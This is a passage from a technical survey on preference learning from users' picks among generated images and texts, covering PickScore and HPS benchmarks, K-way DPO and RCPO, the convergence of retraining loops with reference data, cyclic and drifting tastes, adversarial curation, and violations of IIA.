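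Wu, Sun and colleagues took CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and trained it to raise the match for the image a user picked and lower it for the others. On 5,000 picks from the Discord channel, the trained model identified the picked image 43.5 per cent of the time. People guessing another user's pick were right 42.0 per cent of the time, and CLIP without this training was right about 33 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 26.1 per cent of the time.

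On Pick-a-Pic, a prediction earns a full point if it matches the user's answer and half a point if only one of them is a tie. Kirstain and colleagues report that their model, PickScore, scored 70.5 per cent, while human judges, who were friends and colleagues of the team, scored 68.0 per cent. They call PickScore's performance superhuman but point out that the judges didn't know what the user had in mind. The users who wrote the prompts might well have matched their own earlier choices more often than either the model or the judges did.

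The table lists accuracies in per cent. The figures for the Discord picks come from Wu, Sun and colleagues, the human and chance figures for Pick-a-Pic come from Kirstain and colleagues, and most of the rest come from Ma and colleagues. HPS stands for Human Preference Score, and HPD refers to the matching datasets.

| | Discord picks | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 26.1 | 56.8 | 50 | 50 |
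| People | 42.0 | 68.0 | – | – |
| CLIP, no extra training | 32.9 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| HPS v1 | 43.5 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| PickScore | – | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | – | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPS v3 | – | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPS v1 was trained on 20,205 slates and HPS v2 on about 645,000 paid comparisons, yet HPS v1 better predicts the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users. Their training data also differ in prompts and image sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who judged the images. It still suggests that a large number of paid judgements cannot simply replace picks by people who wanted the image.

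HPS v3's lead on its own dataset comes mostly from a bigger network. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the same data, it reached 63.5 per cent accuracy, against 76.9 per cent for a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. They also changed the loss. Their model gives each image a Gaussian distribution of rewards instead of a single number, to represent uncertainty, and the loss averages the Bradley–Terry probability over these distributions. This change added less, raising accuracy from 70.6 to 72.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic and from 76.3 to 76.9 per cent on HPD v3.

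The paid judgements also support the idea that choices become more consistent as the difference in reward grows. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that judges agreed 93 per cent of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from GLIDE, an older and much weaker model. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which are closer in quality, agreement was 62 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

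### When only the picks survive

A developer with no record of the slates can still compare the picks with fresh samples from the model. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of both. For an output $x$, the log-odds that it came from the picks approach

$$\ln \frac{p_K(x)}{p(x)} = \ln H_K(x),$$

which is the compressed version of the reward that a small slate produces.

We cannot distinguish small slates from weak preferences using only the picks and the base distribution. In the lighthouse example, users choosing from slates of four would produce the same picks as users whose rewards equalled $\ln H_4$ and who chose from unlimited slates.

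A developer who knows $K$ and can still sample from the original model can recover the rewards iteratively. They first guess the weights and simulate slates to find the reweighting factor those weights imply. They then multiply each weight by the observed factor divided by the implied one, and repeat the simulation and update until the two factors agree.

Keeping the rejected images helps a great deal, even if the log has lost track of which slate each came from. Each slate contains $K$ draws from the base distribution and one of them becomes the pick, so the rejected images have distribution $(K p(x) - p_K(x))/(K-1)$. A classifier trained on equal numbers of picked and rejected images then learns

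$$\ln \frac{(K-1)\,H_K(x)}{K - H_K(x)}.$$

For the lighthouses this rises by 0.682 from day to dusk and by 0.678 from dusk to storm, close to the true 0.693. The predicted rate at which storms beat daytime views in direct comparisons rounds to the correct 80 per cent, whereas the picks alone give 72 per cent. Some error remains because the method ignores how strong each image's rivals were. The error would be larger if slates varied more in quality.

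JourneyDB has no rejected images, and its base distribution cannot be sampled. Midjourney has changed its model repeatedly; *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* dates version 2 to April and version 3 to July 2022. A comparison between JourneyDB and new Midjourney images would therefore not separate the effects of users' taste from those of model changes.

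### Training a policy on whole slates

DPO's formula for the reward, $\beta \ln(\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)) + \beta \ln Z$, also fits into the likelihood of a pick from $K$. Every term in the numerator and denominator then contains the factor $Z^\beta$, which depends only on the prompt and cancels:

$$P_\pi(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_K) = \frac{\big(\pi(x_k)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_k)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big(\pi(x_j)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_j)\big)^{\beta}}.$$

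Maximising the logarithm of this probability over many slates trains the policy directly. For $K = 2$ it is ordinary DPO.

With enough slates and users who follow Luce's rule, $K$-way DPO fits a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is the RLHF optimum. Slates of two or four are large enough to reach it, whereas plain fine-tuning on the picks needs very large ones. In the lighthouse example with slates of four, fine-tuning produces storms 19 per cent of the time, and $K$-way DPO with $\beta = 1$ produces them 25 per cent. A smaller $\beta$ raises the share of storms further, whereas fine-tuning would need repeated rounds to do so.

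The source of the slates also affects the two methods differently. Fine-tuning trains the policy to copy the picks, so if another model generated the candidates, the policy learns that model's characteristics along with the users' preferences. For example, a developer could fine-tune Stable Diffusion on Pick-a-Pic's preferred images and find that it had mainly learned to imitate Dreamlike Photoreal, one of the other models in the dataset. In $K$-way DPO, the sampling distribution cancels, as it does when fitting a reward.

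The $K$-way DPO likelihood depends only on the probability ratios between candidates in a slate. If an update halves the probability of every candidate, the likelihood stays the same, and the lost probability can go to responses that no user has seen. Plain fine-tuning penalises such an update because it lowers the probability of the pick.

Wu, Sun and colleagues found another way to use rejected outputs, for image generators that cannot calculate $\pi(x)$. They used their reward model to score images from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and Stable Diffusion images. If the highest-scoring of a prompt's $n$ images had a probability above $2/n$ under Luce's rule, they added it to the training set. They selected bad images by the same test with the scores reversed, and put the words "Weird image." before those images' prompts. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 37,572 good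 images, 21,108 bad ones and about 200,000 others from its original training data. To generate an image, they give the model the user's prompt as usual and "Weird image." as a negative prompt, a description that the model steers away from.

Five people compared the new model with the original on 100 prompts, and the new model won the vote on 72. The gains were largest where the original had made obvious errors, such as distorted limbs. The comparison did not include a version trained only on the good images, so it does not show how much the bad examples contributed.

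### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng extend this approach to other choice models with Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). It accepts any model in which the prompt and the slate affect the choice only through the candidates' rewards, as long as the likelihood is simple enough to optimise. The feedback can be a single pick or an ordered list of the top $k$. One version uses Luce's rule for single picks and the Plackett–Luce model for lists. Tang and Feng note that a similar loss appeared in 2019 work on language models, which did not interpret it as a choice model.

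Their other version uses the Mallows-RMJ model, in which only the order of the candidates matters. If $d$ candidates in the slate rank above $x$, the user picks $x$ with probability

$$\frac{\phi^{d}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}},$$

where $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more consistent users. At $\phi = 0.5$, the four candidates in a slate have probabilities of 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07, whether the best is slightly better than the rest or far better. The model violates Luce's axiom. The better of two candidates wins by two to one when they appear alone, and by four to one over the same rival when a third candidate ranks between them.

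The exact likelihood of this model changes in jumps as the order changes, so gradient methods can't optimise it. Tang and Feng replace the jumps with smooth curves and estimate $\phi$ for each prompt from the uncertainty in the language model's next-word predictions. The smoothed Mallows loss concentrates training on pairs that the policy rates nearly equal. Pairs that the policy ranks strongly the wrong way have almost no influence, whereas in DPO they have the most. This makes the method less sensitive to wrong labels, but it may also leave serious errors uncorrected.

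In the experiments, a language model wrote five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them in place of people. The $K$-way methods learned from the top one or two of the five, while the standard pairwise methods learned from the best and worst responses. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged the trained models' answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 tests how well models follow general instructions and also reports a win rate adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard contains technical problems, and UltraFeedback is the source of the training prompts.

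| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| DPO, all pairs from top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| Luce, single pick | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
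| Mallows, best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Mallows, single pick | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

Tang and Feng report that their best method beats IPO, a pairwise method with a bounded objective, by 19.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. IPO is the strongest outside baseline because they count DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, as special cases of their framework. Their best method leads DPO by 12.8 points, but by only 0.7 after adjustment for length. Their version for a single pick under Luce's rule leads DPO by 7.8 points before the adjustment and 0.1 after it. Much of the gain on this test therefore seems to come from longer answers.

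The results also depend on which model judges the answers. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers, DPO scored 25.9 per cent, Luce with a single pick 25.1 and Mallows with the top two 25.8. The Mallows version trained on ordinary pairs scored highest, at 27.4, followed by SimPO at 27.2. These differences are within the margin of error, so the test gives no clear evidence that learning from larger slates helps.

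The poor result for splitting is also hard to attribute to the choice model. DPO on all pairs scored eight points lower on the length-adjusted test than DPO on one pair per prompt, and it took 11.5 hours to train, against 1.5 for ordinary DPO and 3.5 for the $K$-way methods. Under Luce's rule, splitting a pick should reduce precision only slightly. But the reward model ranks without noise, so the likelihood keeps rising as the policy exaggerates the differences between responses, and using seven pairs per prompt adds many more training steps in which this can happen. A comparison with equal numbers of training steps would show whether the extra steps caused the poor result.

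Most of the benefit from larger slates came from adding a third response. With the Mallows loss and a single pick, the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.7 per cent for two responses, 50.5 for three and 51.2 for five. Ranking more than the top two responses didn't help. With five responses, the win rate fell from 53.0 per cent when the top two were ranked to 51.1 when the top four were. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise.

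## Retraining on picked outputs, round after round

A developer who trains a model on picks can show users the new model's outputs, collect more picks and train again. The distribution of one round's picks becomes the base distribution for the next. With very large slates and Luce's rule, $t$ rounds have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, so the penalty for diverging from the first model shrinks with each round. Small slates have no such formula, but repeated retraining still converges to the same limit.

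### Training on picks alone

Ferbach and colleagues prove this by following the mean weight from round to round. In a slate with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, a user who follows Luce's rule keeps an output with average weight $\sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i$. This exceeds the plain average of the slate by

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i w_i = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\sum_{i<j}(w_i - w_j)^2}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

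A slate with one daytime view and one storm, for example, has average weight 2.5, and the pick has average weight 17/5, or 3.4. To get a bound for all slates, replace the sum in the denominator by the most it could be, $K$ times the highest weight $w_{\max}$. Each squared difference averages twice the variance of the weights, and there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[w]}{w_{\max}}.$$

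This is Lemma 2.2 in their paper. The lighthouses have mean weight 1.6 and variance 0.84, so one round with slates of two must raise the mean weight to at least 1.705. The actual picks, with shares of 0.504, 0.350 and 0.146, have mean weight 1.788. The bound is low because it is calculated as if every slate held two storms, with a total weight of 8, while the average total is 3.2.

The mean weight can never exceed $w_{\max}$, so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum. The variances therefore have a finite sum too, and must shrink to zero. In the end all outputs have the same weight, which must be the highest one because picking never lowers the share of the best outputs.

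| Rounds | Day, dusk, storm ($K = 2$) | Day, dusk, storm ($K \to \infty$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.504, 0.350, 0.146 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.401, 0.392, 0.207 | 0.176, 0.353, 0.471 |
| 5 | 0.131, 0.396, 0.473 | 0.005, 0.085, 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.004, 0.128, 0.867 | 0.000, 0.003, 0.997 |

With slates of two, the share of dusk views rises for four rounds to 42 per cent, then falls. Dusk views do well while most of their rivals are daytime views and badly once storms are common. A developer who checked the model after three rounds would find it more varied than the original and might not expect the collapse that follows.

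By Theorem 2.1 in the same paper, if the first model gave its best outputs positive probability, the model converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged. The divergence of this limit from the current model is minus the logarithm of the current share of best outputs. For slates of two, it is 0.14 nats after ten rounds. If rewards vary continuously and the top value has zero probability, the model instead concentrates on an ever smaller region of outputs with rewards just below the top value.

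As long as each new model copies the picks exactly, noise in users' choices changes only the speed of the loop, not its limit. Suppose users preferred storms to dusk views only 51 per cent of the time, a reward difference of 0.04. With very large slates, the odds of storm against dusk would take 25 rounds to grow by a factor of $e$, but storms would still take over.

Real training sets are finite, which matters most when the best outputs are rare. If a type of output makes up one in 10,000 picks, a training set of 2,500 picks has a 78 per cent chance of containing no example of it. The next model may then stop producing that type, and the loop would converge to the best of the remaining types.

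### Experiments on small photographs

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They started with a flow-matching model, which generates pictures by gradually transforming noise, trained on the dataset's 50,000 training images. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and simulated users following Luce's rule kept 2,500 of them for retraining. The rewards came from a classifier that sorts images into the ten classes with 92.39 per cent accuracy.

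One run used five times the classifier's probability of "airplane" as the reward. Over ten rounds of retraining, the average reward rose steadily and the model collapsed to generating only airplanes, as the theory predicts. But the simulated user's preference was very strong. Given one image with an airplane probability of 1 and another with a probability of 0, the user would pick the first 148 times out of 149.

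In another experiment, the reward was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whichever class that was, so no class had an advantage by design. The class shares still became more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Someone who filters images for clarity could unintentionally change what the images depict in the same way.

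Ferbach and colleagues then repeated the confidence run, adding two real photographs to each round's training set for every picked image. The class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a time, then levelled off.

They also used FID, a standard score, to measure how far the set of generated images differed from real ones. FID rose sharply in both runs without real data. They attribute this mainly to the lopsided classes, since precision, a measure of how realistic individual images are, rose in all three settings. A loop can thus make individual images more realistic while the set as a whole moves further from real images. Because a classifier made the choices, these runs test the mathematics of the loop but provide no evidence about human taste.

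On a simpler problem, the model collapsed onto the predicted region. The data were points in eight clusters, and the reward was constant within a radius of 1 around one cluster's centre and fell with distance beyond that. After five rounds of retraining on samples picked from pairs, the model produced points only around that centre. When retrained on equal parts real and picked data, it kept all eight clusters but put more points near the favoured one.

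### Adding reference data

Retraining can change a model even when no one picks among its outputs. An ideal model retrained on its own unselected outputs would stay the same, but real networks make small errors, which can build up until the outputs degrade, a problem called model collapse. Including real data in every round can limit these errors. An earlier proof of stability applied only when less than a third of the training data was synthetic. Ferbach and colleagues extend it to larger synthetic shares, provided the network can fit the real data closely enough.

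When users pick the synthetic part, real data can no longer hold the model in place, because picking changes any distribution with unequal rewards. Let $\alpha$ be the reference share, the fraction of each training set drawn from a fixed reference distribution. This may consist of real photographs or of outputs saved from the first model. The loop becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_t(x)\, H_K(x),$$

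where $H_K$ is the reweighting factor for slates drawn from $p_t$. Ferbach and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the ratio of picked to reference data, so $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

If the loop starts from the reference distribution, their Theorem 2.3 guarantees that in every later round

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w] + \alpha^2(1-\alpha)\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}{w_{\max}}.$$

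For lighthouses in slates of two with half reference data, the guaranteed mean weight is 1.613. The loop actually settles at shares of 0.494, 0.336 and 0.169, with a mean weight of 1.844.

Theorem 2.4 limits how far the model can move. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le -\ln\big(1 - \lambda(K-1)\big).$$

The proof uses only the fact that picking multiplies no probability by more than $K$. If no output is more than $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ times as common as in the reference, one more round cannot make any output exceed that limit. The bound is very loose. With slates of two and four-fifths reference data, it is 0.29 nats, whereas the lighthouses settle about 0.0015 nats from the reference. The condition is also strict. The CIFAR-10 run with real data, where $\lambda = 1/2$, satisfies it only if its slates held two images.

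A simpler guarantee holds for any slate size. After the first round, each output has at least $\alpha$ times its reference probability, because a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set comes from the reference. With half reference data, at least 30 per cent of lighthouses remain daytime views, however much users dislike them. Reference data can also add types of image that the first model never drew. If real photographs show lighthouses struck by lightning, the model can learn to draw them, and users can then pick them.

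### Does the mixed loop settle down?

A bounded distance from the reference still allows the model to wander. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove that it converges when

$$\alpha > \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The proof measures the distance between two models by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If two models are a distance $d$ apart, we can draw one output from each so that the two outputs differ with probability $d$. Two slates of $K$ outputs drawn this way differ somewhere with probability at most $Kd$, and identical slates lead to identical picks. The distributions of picks are therefore at most $Kd$ apart, and mixing in the reference data reduces this bound to $K(1-\alpha)d$.

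When $K(1-\alpha)$ is below one, every round brings the two models closer together. All starting points then lead to the same limit, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most $K(1-\alpha)$. With slates of two samples ($K=2$) and 80% reference data ($\alpha=0.8$), this factor is 0.4.

The required reference share rises with slate size, from above 50 per cent for slates of two to above 75 per cent for four and above 95 per cent for twenty. Zhao, Fu and Pham leave open what happens below this threshold and ask whether it is sharp. The lighthouse loop with slates of two and half reference data lies exactly on the threshold and still converges. For unlimited slates, a different way of measuring distance yields convergence with any positive reference share, if the best outputs have positive probability under the reference and all weights stay above some positive level. The condition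 for finite slates therefore probably comes from the method of proof, since it would be odd for large finite slates to need almost pure reference data when unlimited ones need hardly any.

The paper misdescribes the earlier work in two places. Ferbach and colleagues' user picks at random according to Luce's rule, but the paper's introduction describes the user as always picking the winner. The reference share is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which a later remark in the paper uses, but a note to one of its tables gives it as $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the share of picked data.

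The title's heterogeneous users also differ only in a limited sense. Each candidate's reward gets its own independent noise before the user applies Luce's rule, which rules out a user who likes everything red, because that taste would raise the rewards of all the red candidates together. In very large slates, the noise matters only through each output's average weight, so users behave as if they shared one reward function. That average favours divisive outputs. If a picture's reward is 1 higher than usual for half the users and 1 lower for the rest, its average weight is the same as if its reward were 0.43 higher for everyone.

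### The limit is not an RLHF optimum

For very large slates, Zhao, Fu and Pham find the limit of the mixed loop in closed form. Let $c$ be the mean weight at the limit. A distribution that no longer changes must satisfy $p = \alpha p_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,p\,w/c$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{1 - (1-\alpha)\,w(x)/c},$$

with $c$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Wei and colleagues derive the same formula for users of any sharpness. With half reference data, the lighthouses have $c \approx 2.328$ and settle near 0.382, 0.263 and 0.355.

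No value of $\beta$ produces these shares. An exponential tilt would multiply the odds of dusk against day and the odds of storm against dusk by the same factor, because the two steps in reward are equal. The mixed loop multiplies the first odds by 1.4 and the second by 4.0. An RLHF developer would need $\beta \approx 2.2$ to match the first change and $\beta \approx 0.5$ to match the second. A tilt with the same share of storms would give 27 per cent daytime views and 38 per cent dusk views, roughly the reverse of the mixed loop's shares.

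Repeated picking explains the pattern. Each round increases the best type's share of the picked part of the training set, while the reference part keeps adding back the original mix. Dusk views gain little from either because they are less common than daytime views in the reference and lose to storms in the slates.

The limit does maximise another objective, namely

$$(1-\alpha)\ln \mathbb{E}_p[w] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, p).$$

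Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ equals a constant at the maximum. This gives $(1-\alpha)w(x)/c + \alpha p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)/p(x) = 1$, which rearranges to the closed form. The objective uses the logarithm of the mean weight where RLHF uses the mean reward, and it swaps the two distributions in the divergence. The penalty is therefore infinite if the model gives zero probability to an output the reference can produce, whereas in RLHF it is infinite if the model can produce an output the reference cannot.

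The mixed loop is somewhat inefficient by RLHF's standard. It reaches a mean reward of 0.674 at a divergence of 0.243 nats from the reference, while a tilt with the same divergence reaches 0.698. But the loop keeps producing every type at or above a known minimum rate.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) calls mixing in real data a partial remedy that does not fully restore diversity. That is fair if the goal is to preserve the original mix, since storms end up three and a half times as common as in the reference. But in this example, the three types are closer to equally common at the limit than at the start, because the users' favourite happened to be the rarest.

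### Small changes in taste

Zhao, Fu and Pham also show that, without reference data, a slight change in the rewards can completely change the outcome. If storms with lightning have a reward 0.001 higher than storms without, the loop ends with lightning in every picture, and if their reward is 0.001 lower, it ends with lightning in none. Their Theorem 5.2 shows more generally that when some outputs have rewards just below the best, an equally small change in the rewards can lead to a limit that shares no outputs with the old one.

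This describes the long run. At a difference of 0.001, even with very large slates, it takes 1,000 rounds to change the odds by a factor of $e$, and few developers would retrain a model that many times. Over ten rounds, the odds would change by about one per cent.

Reference data remove the problem in the limit too. If no reward changes by more than $\eta$ and $\rho = K(1-\alpha)$ is below one, the model's distribution never moves by more than $\eta\rho/(4(1-\rho))$ in total variation. With slates of two, four-fifths reference data and reward changes of up to 0.1, no type's share can shift by more than 1.7 percentage points in any round.

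### Preferences that go round in a circle

So far a reward function has determined where the loop ends. Suppose instead that users always prefer dusk to day, storm to dusk and day to storm. With slates of two and shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ for day, dusk and storm, one round gives

$$a' = a(1 + c - b), \qquad b' = b(1 + a - c), \qquad c' = c(1 + b - a).$$

If the three shares are equal, nothing changes. Any imbalance grows. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, with a share of one third for each type. Over one round the divergence from $u$ to the model changes by

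$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p_{t+1}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p_t) = -\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\ln(1+c-b) + \ln(1+a-c) + \ln(1+b-a)\big].$$

The three numbers inside the logarithms have an average of 1. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of their logarithms is at most $\ln 1 = 0$. The divergence therefore never falls, and it rises unless the shares are equal.

| Rounds | Day | Dusk | Storm | Divergence from $u$ to the model |
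|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.454 | 0.321 | 0.041 |
| 9 | 0.290 | 0.158 | 0.552 | 0.127 |
| 13 | 0.720 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.375 |
| 18 | 0.011 | 0.911 | 0.078 | 1.278 |

The types take turns in the lead, and each lead is larger than the last. If the preferences were weaker but still circular, the swings would be slower but wouldn't stop. In a real loop, some type would eventually be missing from a training set by chance. If storms disappeared, dusk views would win for good, because only storms beat them. The final model would depend on which type vanished first, and no reward function could have predicted the outcome.

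A modest amount of balanced reference data prevents this. When shares are nearly equal, one round multiplies the imbalance by $\sqrt{4/3}$, or about 1.15, so a reference share above 13 per cent is enough to shrink it. The general convergence condition still holds, because its proof relies on identical slates leading to identical picks, not on Luce's rule.

### Preferences that drift with exposure

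Tastes may also change because of the pictures people see. Wei and colleagues model this by describing each output $x$ with a list of features $\varphi(x)$, a vector of length one, and users' current taste with a vector $v_t$ in the same space. The reward is the inner product $v_t \cdot \varphi(x)$, which is high when the output has the features that users like. Users pick by Luce's rule with sharpness $\tau$, the developer retrains the model, and users' taste then moves a fraction $b$ of the way towards the new model's average output:

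$$v_{t+1} = (1-b)\,v_t + b\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)].$$

When users' preferences are fixed, their rewards determine which outputs dominate, but when preferences drift, the result also depends on how often the model already produces each output. In the extreme case where taste adapts completely after each round and the three lighthouse types have no features in common, each type's reward equals its share of the model's output, so the most common type becomes the most popular. If users have adapted to the original mix of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the plain daytime view takes over and the storms disappear.

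Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, every output is a possible resting point, where the model produces only that output and users have come to like it best. They also prove that an output with a large enough head start will reach this state if no other output has the same features. For slates of two, sharpness 1 and outputs without common features, the theorem requires the model to already produce the eventual winner more than 95 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore shows that near-total dominance by one output is stable, but not how it arises from an even start.

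The CIFAR-10 experiments begin with roughly equal classes. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, a simulated user with sharpness 5 picked 5,000 of them as if from unlimited slates, and the developer retrained the model on the picks. When the user initially preferred airplanes, their share rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent, and cats took over in the same way when the user initially preferred cats. Drift in the user's taste probably contributed little. At the adaptation rate of 0.01, 82 per cent of the original taste remains after 20 rounds, and a fixed preference of that strength would lead to the same collapse.

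Enough reference data again gives a single limit, regardless of the first model and the users' initial taste. However, the proof requires reference data to make up more than 99.7 per cent of the training set at sharpness 1. The experiments used 90 per cent at sharpness 5, far below what the theorem requires at that sharpness, and the classes still stayed close to equal for both initial tastes. This is largely because the reference data was split equally among the classes, so a 90 per cent share keeps each class between 9 and 19 per cent of the training set.

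Wei and colleagues used this floor in trying to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 per cent of the output each while spending as little as possible on reference images. Images of these four classes were priced at 25 to 30 times those of the cheapest classes. Under their method, reference images made up about a third of the training set. Each of the four classes must then make up about 24 per cent of the reference images to reach 8 per cent of the whole set. Together the four take up 97 per cent of the reference images, so the other classes stay in the output mostly because users pick them.

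After 20 rounds, all four classes were above the target, using 44,043 units per round. Evenly divided reference data missed the target with 41,000 units and met it with 65,600. An amount between those two might also have been enough, so the reduction could be smaller than the comparison suggests.

The drift equation is an assumption. Wei and colleagues support it with studies in which AI writing assistants changed people's opinions and made their writing more alike. The long-run predictions depend on whether people's taste in pictures moves towards whatever a generator shows them, and how fast. Both would need separate evidence.

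### Dishonest picks

Some picks may come from people who want to mislead the developer. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a fraction $f$ of picks follow a different reward, with weights $\tilde w$ in place of the honest users' $w$. For very large slates, the honest users' mean weight after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[w] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w] + (1-f)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]} + f\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[w, \tilde w]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\tilde w]}.$$

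Honest picks always raise the mean weight. The effect of dishonest picks depends on the covariance, which is positive when dishonest users favour outputs that also tend to be good. Careless or eccentric picks therefore often do little harm, because even users with strange tastes usually avoid obvious failures. When the covariance is negative, the two terms have opposite signs, and a large enough fraction of dishonest picks makes the model worse for honest users.

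Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. A fixed share of reference data dilutes honest and dishonest picks alike, so it limits the damage in each round but does not change which kind prevails. To change that, a developer would have to find the dishonest picks and remove them or give them less weight.

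## When candidates resemble each other

Luce's rule assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds of picking one candidate over another don't depend on which other candidates are shown. That assumption is doubtful when some candidates are near-copies of each other, as samples from a single model often are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85 per cent compared time to a river. Four answers drawn at random from those 617 would all use the river metaphor about half the time.

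Their paper criticises *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that different models repeat the same phrases and ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that one idea dominates the time metaphors but object to how *Artificial Hivemind* measured repetition. It compared answers by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and counted a score above a threshold such as 0.8 as convergence. But 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that express different ideas also score above 0.8. The same problem arises when counting near-copies in slates.

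### Buses, cats and dogs

The standard counterexample to IIA involves a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. With equal weights, Luce's rule gives each option one third, so the chance of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) credits the example to Debreu.

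The same thing can happen with pictures. Suppose a model asked for "a pet" draws cats with probability 0.9 and dogs with probability 0.1, and users value all the pictures equally. Under Luce's rule picking changes nothing, and dogs remain at 10 per cent. Now suppose users first choose an animal, with even odds when both appear, and then choose one of its pictures at random. A slate of four contains both animals with probability $1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4 = 0.3438$, and only dogs with probability 0.0001. The share of dogs among the picks is therefore

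$$0.0001 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.3438 = 0.172.$$

| Slate size $K$ | Dogs among picks, Luce's rule | Dogs among picks, animal first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.172 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.285 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.439 |
| ∞ | 0.100 | 0.500 |

Picking can thus add variety where Luce's rule predicts no change. It can also increase the share of the less popular type. If users choose the cat two-thirds of the time when both animals appear, dogs rise to 11.5 per cent of picks from slates of four. Under Luce's rule, with cats given twice the weight of dogs, their share would fall to 6.0 per cent.

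The link with RLHF also fails, because no fixed reward function can account for users' picks when the model's sampling rates change. With even odds and very large slates, dogs make up half the picks whether the model draws them 10 per cent of the time or 1 per cent. An exponential tilt would have to give dogs a reward 2.2 higher than cats in the first case and 4.6 higher in the second, although users like both equally.

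Retraining on the picks moves the model towards an even mix. With slates of four, the share of dogs rises from 10 per cent to 17, 27, 36 and 42 over four rounds and approaches 50. This assumes that users keep choosing by animal. Someone who cares about the breed or the background would group the same pictures differently.

### Rewards fitted to slates with copies

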